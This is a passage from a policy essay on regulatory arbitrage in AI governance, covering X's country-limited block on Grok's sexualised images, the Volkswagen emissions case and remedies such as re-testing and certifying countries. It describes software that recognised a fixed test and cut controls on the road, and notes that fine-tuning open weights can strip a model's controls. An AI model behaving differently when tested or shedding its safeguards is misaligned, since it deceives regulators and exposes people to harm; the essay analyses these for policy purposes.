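Companies can also engage in regulatory arbitrage, arranging their business so that the least demanding regulator's rules apply. In the invented case, the developer might correct the chatbot in A, where it is under an order, and leave the pharmacy app in B unchanged.

### Four forms of arbitrage

A developer can move its head office, or only its testing, to a lenient country. The move does little to free it from the rules in the countries where it sells, because laws like the EU's AI Act also cover foreign sellers. But it changes which officials can inspect its offices and question its engineers. Testing is easier to move than a head office, since engineers in one country can run an experimental agent on rented computers in another.

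Where countries accept each other's approvals, a company can apply in the one with the least demanding review and then sell in all of them. Few AI products need approval today, so this is mainly a risk for future recognition agreements, but medical software is an exception. In the EU, the maker of a higher-risk product chooses among dozens of certification bodies, and a certificate from any of them is valid in every member state.

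A company can also switch off a harmful feature in the countries that object to it and leave it on elsewhere. Or it can publish a model's weights, which no authority can then recall. *Beyond Training* notes that anyone who fine-tunes such a model can remove its internal controls, although controls on the platform that hosts it may remain. People who run the model on their own computers avoid the platform's controls too. There is no well-documented case of a developer publishing weights to escape a restriction, but the effect is the same whatever the motive, so authorities need to test open-weight models before release.

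### Grok's country-by-country block

X issued a statement about Grok's sexualised images on 14 January 2026. According to the text published by DW, X had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing for all users, but it blocked users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". TechSpot (2026) names Britain as one of those jurisdictions.

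The block on generating images makes each country's protection depend on X's reading of that country's law. A woman in a country with no law on such images gets no protection from it, although the harm to her is the same. The block also depends on the user's location, not the victim's, so someone in an unblocked country could still generate an image of a British woman and send it to her colleagues.

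The statement covered only the Grok account and Grok inside X. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that the next morning free users could still reach the editing tool through a button on X and on Grok's separate website and app. A free account in California could still generate images of people in bikinis. The Associated Press checked within a day of the announcement, so X may not have finished making the change.

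Chmura (2026) argues in *Deepfake Regulation Accelerates After Grok Controversy* that uncoordinated investigations let platforms satisfy the most demanding regulators and treat the others as less important. X's block fits that description, but simply following each country's law would produce the same pattern.

Authorities could use such blocks as a trigger. If a company switches off a feature in one country after a regulator complains, it should have to tell the authorities wherever the feature is still on and explain why it hasn't been switched off there. Some explanations will be good, such as that B's law allows the images if the person consents. If the only explanation is that nobody in B has complained, B should open an inquiry.

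### The Volkswagen emissions case

Before a new car model could go on sale in the EU, one national authority had to certify that it met the EU's safety and environmental rules. The carmaker chose which of the 28 national authorities to apply to, and the other member states had to recognise the certificate.

The European Parliament set up an inquiry into this system after the scandal. Gieseke and Gerbrandy (2017), in *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector*, concluded that carmakers were in principle free to pick the authority with the most flexible reading of the rules and the lowest fees. If one authority rejected a model, no effective system stopped the carmaker from applying to another authority. Carmakers also chose the firms that ran the tests, and most tests took place in the carmakers' own laboratories.

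The emissions test followed a fixed 20-minute routine, and Volkswagen wrote software that recognised it. The software ran the emission controls in full during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

European officials had known for years that diesel cars were dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. A 2013 report from the European Commission's research centre discussed the possible use of cheating software, but no EU or national authority looked for any before September 2015. The software was discovered in the United States, which requires its own approval for cars and had not relied on the European certificates. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking American law. The company then admitted that the software was in 11 million vehicles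 worldwide, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

EU countries now had a foreign finding about cars on their own roads, but most could do little in response. Only the authority that had approved a model could effectively withdraw the approval. Other states could refuse to register a seriously harmful new model for up to six months, but most of the affected cars were already on the road. Gieseke and Gerbrandy reported that by March 2017 no state had withdrawn an approval.

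Volkswagen's penalties varied widely between countries. In the United States, it had to set aside more than $9.7 billion for settlements and repair most of its diesel cars or take them off the market. By early 2019 no EU country had penalised a carmaker for breaking the approval rules, though some had imposed penalties under other laws. Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi agreed to pay €1.8 billion in Germany, while Italy fined the group €5 million and the Netherlands €450,000. Volkswagen recalled more than 8 million cars in the EU, mostly to update their software. Motoring clubs tested nine recalled cars and found that emissions had fallen by only 25% on average.

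The Volkswagen case is a stronger warning about authorities relying on each other's approvals than about companies seeking out a lenient authority. There is little evidence that Volkswagen did the latter. Many of its approvals came from Germany, its home country, and no authority elsewhere in the EU caught the software either. Most authorities had little reason to examine a car that another had already approved, and the one that could withdraw the approval would have had to admit its own mistake. The FAA, which had certified the 737 MAX, faced the same conflict after the plane's second crash.

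### What the EU changed

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which has applied since September 2020, ended the approving authority's sole control over an approval. Under Article 54, an authority that finds another's approval in breach of the rules must refuse to recognise it and must notify the approving authority, the other member states and the Commission. If the approving authority confirms the breach within a month, it must withdraw the approval. If it objects, the Commission decides.

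The Commission can now also test cars, order recalls and suspend or withdraw approvals. It can fine a company up to €30,000 per vehicle if no member state has already fined it. Countries must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered, and at least five a year, but only a fifth of these tests must cover emissions. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the Netherlands might have to check the emissions of just three cars a year.

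Carmakers still choose which authority to apply to, so the reform relies on other authorities to catch bad approvals afterwards. This is sensible, but it works only if those authorities run enough tests.

### Do AI companies move or withhold products?

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive them away. The record so far contains several withheld or delayed products and very few moves.

| Company | What happened | What followed |
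|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Stopped offering its service in Canada in 2020, during a privacy investigation | Canadian regulators found that it had broken the law |
| Google | Left the EU out when it opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023; Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information | Launched in the EU in July 2023 |
| Meta | Put off its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, after the Irish regulator objected to its training on users' posts | Launched there in March 2025 with fewer features |
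| Apple | Said in June 2024 that EU competition rules would delay its AI features | Reached European iPhones in spring 2025 |
| Meta | Withheld the licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models from people and companies based in the EU, in September 2024 | Europeans could still use products that others built on them |
| OpenAI | Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that it might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act | Altman said days later that it had no plans to leave |
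| OpenAI | Warned in August 2024 that a California safety bill could drive companies out of the state | The governor vetoed it; a narrower law has applied since January 2026, and OpenAI's head office is still in San Francisco |

The last two rows are threats that OpenAI did not carry out. In the other rows, companies actually withheld products from strict countries, but they did not move to lenient ones. Their stated reasons should be treated with some caution, because a company fighting a rule gains from blaming it for a delay. Apple, for example, was in dispute with the Commission over the same competition rules at the time.

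In the best-known relocation, Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Press reports linked the move to American limits on investment in Chinese AI, not to safety rules.

This evidence mostly concerns big companies. Small ones can move unnoticed, and some that Ofcom fined are hard to trace. So a large developer's threat to leave is weak, but authorities should expect small companies that build on downloaded models to exploit weaker regulators.

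### Standards, re-tests and peer review

Countries can set minimum standards before they recognise each other's decisions, but those standards also have to require checks that companies cannot predict. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests even though all the EU authorities applied the same limits and the same test.

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, proposes a more modest agreement on what an AI evaluation report must contain. Each report would state the exact model, who tested it and with what access, the methods and statistics, the hazards covered, and the known limitations. A regulator in Canberra could then read a report written for Brussels and judge whether the testing was good enough. Such reliance gives a company less to exploit than recognition does, because regulators could see from the report that an evaluation was superficial. But the report would not reveal what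 the company had hidden from the evaluators.

A right to re-test deals with that problem better. It would have helped most in the Volkswagen case, because one suspicious authority could have tested a car on the road and acted on the result. Re-testing costs more, as portable emissions-testing equipment can cost about €80,000. Putting dosing questions to a chatbot is far cheaper, so there is less excuse for leaving the right out of an AI agreement.

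Peer review examines the authority itself, as ICAO's audits do for aviation regulators. Under the 2018 regulation, authorities may have to let colleagues from two other member states evaluate how they assess and monitor the firms that run the tests. This can reveal staff shortages or conflicts of interest, but it covers procedures, so it would probably not have found Volkswagen's software. Reviewers may also go easy on colleagues who will later review them.

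Of these remedies, B should insist on a right to re-test. Common standards and peer review help B decide how often to use it.

### Certifying countries

A more ambitious remedy is to make market access depend on certification. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to write agreed minimum standards into its law and show that it can enforce them. One possible standard would require the country to license developers, large data centres and every model trained with more than a set amount of computing.

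Member states would ban imports of any product whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries. A developer that moved to a lenient country would lose its customers in every member state, so moving would no longer be profitable.

Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Normally, a country that punishes a rule-breaker bears the burden alone and is tempted to leave enforcement to others. Under this condition, a member that stopped enforcing the bans would lose its own certificate.

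The model is aviation, where the FAA can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country does not meet ICAO's standards. Trager and colleagues point out that accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when countries founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines and navigation explain some of the drop, so the figures do not show how much certification contributed. It is also harder to stop a chatbot's answer at a border than an airliner, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

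One objection is that the ban may violate trade law. Judges at the World Trade Organization would ask how important the protected interest is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think a ban based on international standards would probably pass. The last question looks hardest, because a ban on everything from an uncertified country also covers safe products, and a company there could offer to have its app tested.

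Poorer countries might be unable to qualify. The proposal would lower their costs considerably, because the organisation would monitor companies for any country that asked, and the country would only have to impose the penalties. But until a country qualified, its software firms could lose their foreign customers, even if they only built apps on an American model. Trager and colleagues also consider reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, so poorer countries might have to follow standards they had little part in writing.

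The hardest problem is a major power that stays out. Trager and colleagues concede that the agreement might weaken or collapse if a key state left. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign even the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026. If it refused certification, members would have to ban the American models their own businesses use or waive the rule, and most would probably waive it. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of like-minded countries could start without the United States, but that group would face the same choice.

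Certification also would not have prevented the Volkswagen scandal. Germany had the laws, staff and expertise, and would surely have qualified. Members would therefore still need the right to re-test products from certified countries.

### Whether the strictest country would control the market

Strong remedies raise the opposite worry, that the strictest country would decide what everyone else may use. Suppose ten countries each issue 20 orders a year against AI products. If each automatically adopted all the others' orders, every country would have 200 new restrictions a year, 180 of them written by foreign officials. A developer would have to satisfy the strictest of the ten on every question, including what a chatbot may say about politics.

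Limiting default measures to a short list of grave harms avoids most of this. If two of each country's 20 orders concern listed harms, each country would receive 18 foreign orders a year that lead to a temporary measure unless it opts out, and the other 162 would lead only to questions and tests. The list should name injuries rather than broken rules, so that an order against a chatbot for insulting A's king would have no effect in B.

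Strict rules can also spread without any trigger. Trager and colleagues note that Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft adopted the EU's privacy policy to keep access to the European market. Christoph expects AI rules to spread similarly if preparing one set of compliance documents for all countries costs less than preparing several.

Companies have less reason to apply a strict rule everywhere when they can easily offer different versions of a product in different countries. X changed Grok's image editing for all users but its image generation only in some countries, and announced both changes in the same statement. A small country with strict rules therefore has little control over the world market, because a developer can disable the feature there and keep offering it elsewhere.

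A large country might use its power to stretch the list of grave harms to cover products it dislikes. In the EU, a dispute goes to the Commission if one state objects, but countries without a shared body to settle disputes could only opt out. They should publish how often they opt out of each country's orders. If most of them keep rejecting one authority's orders after running their own tests, the others have good reason to give its next finding less weight.
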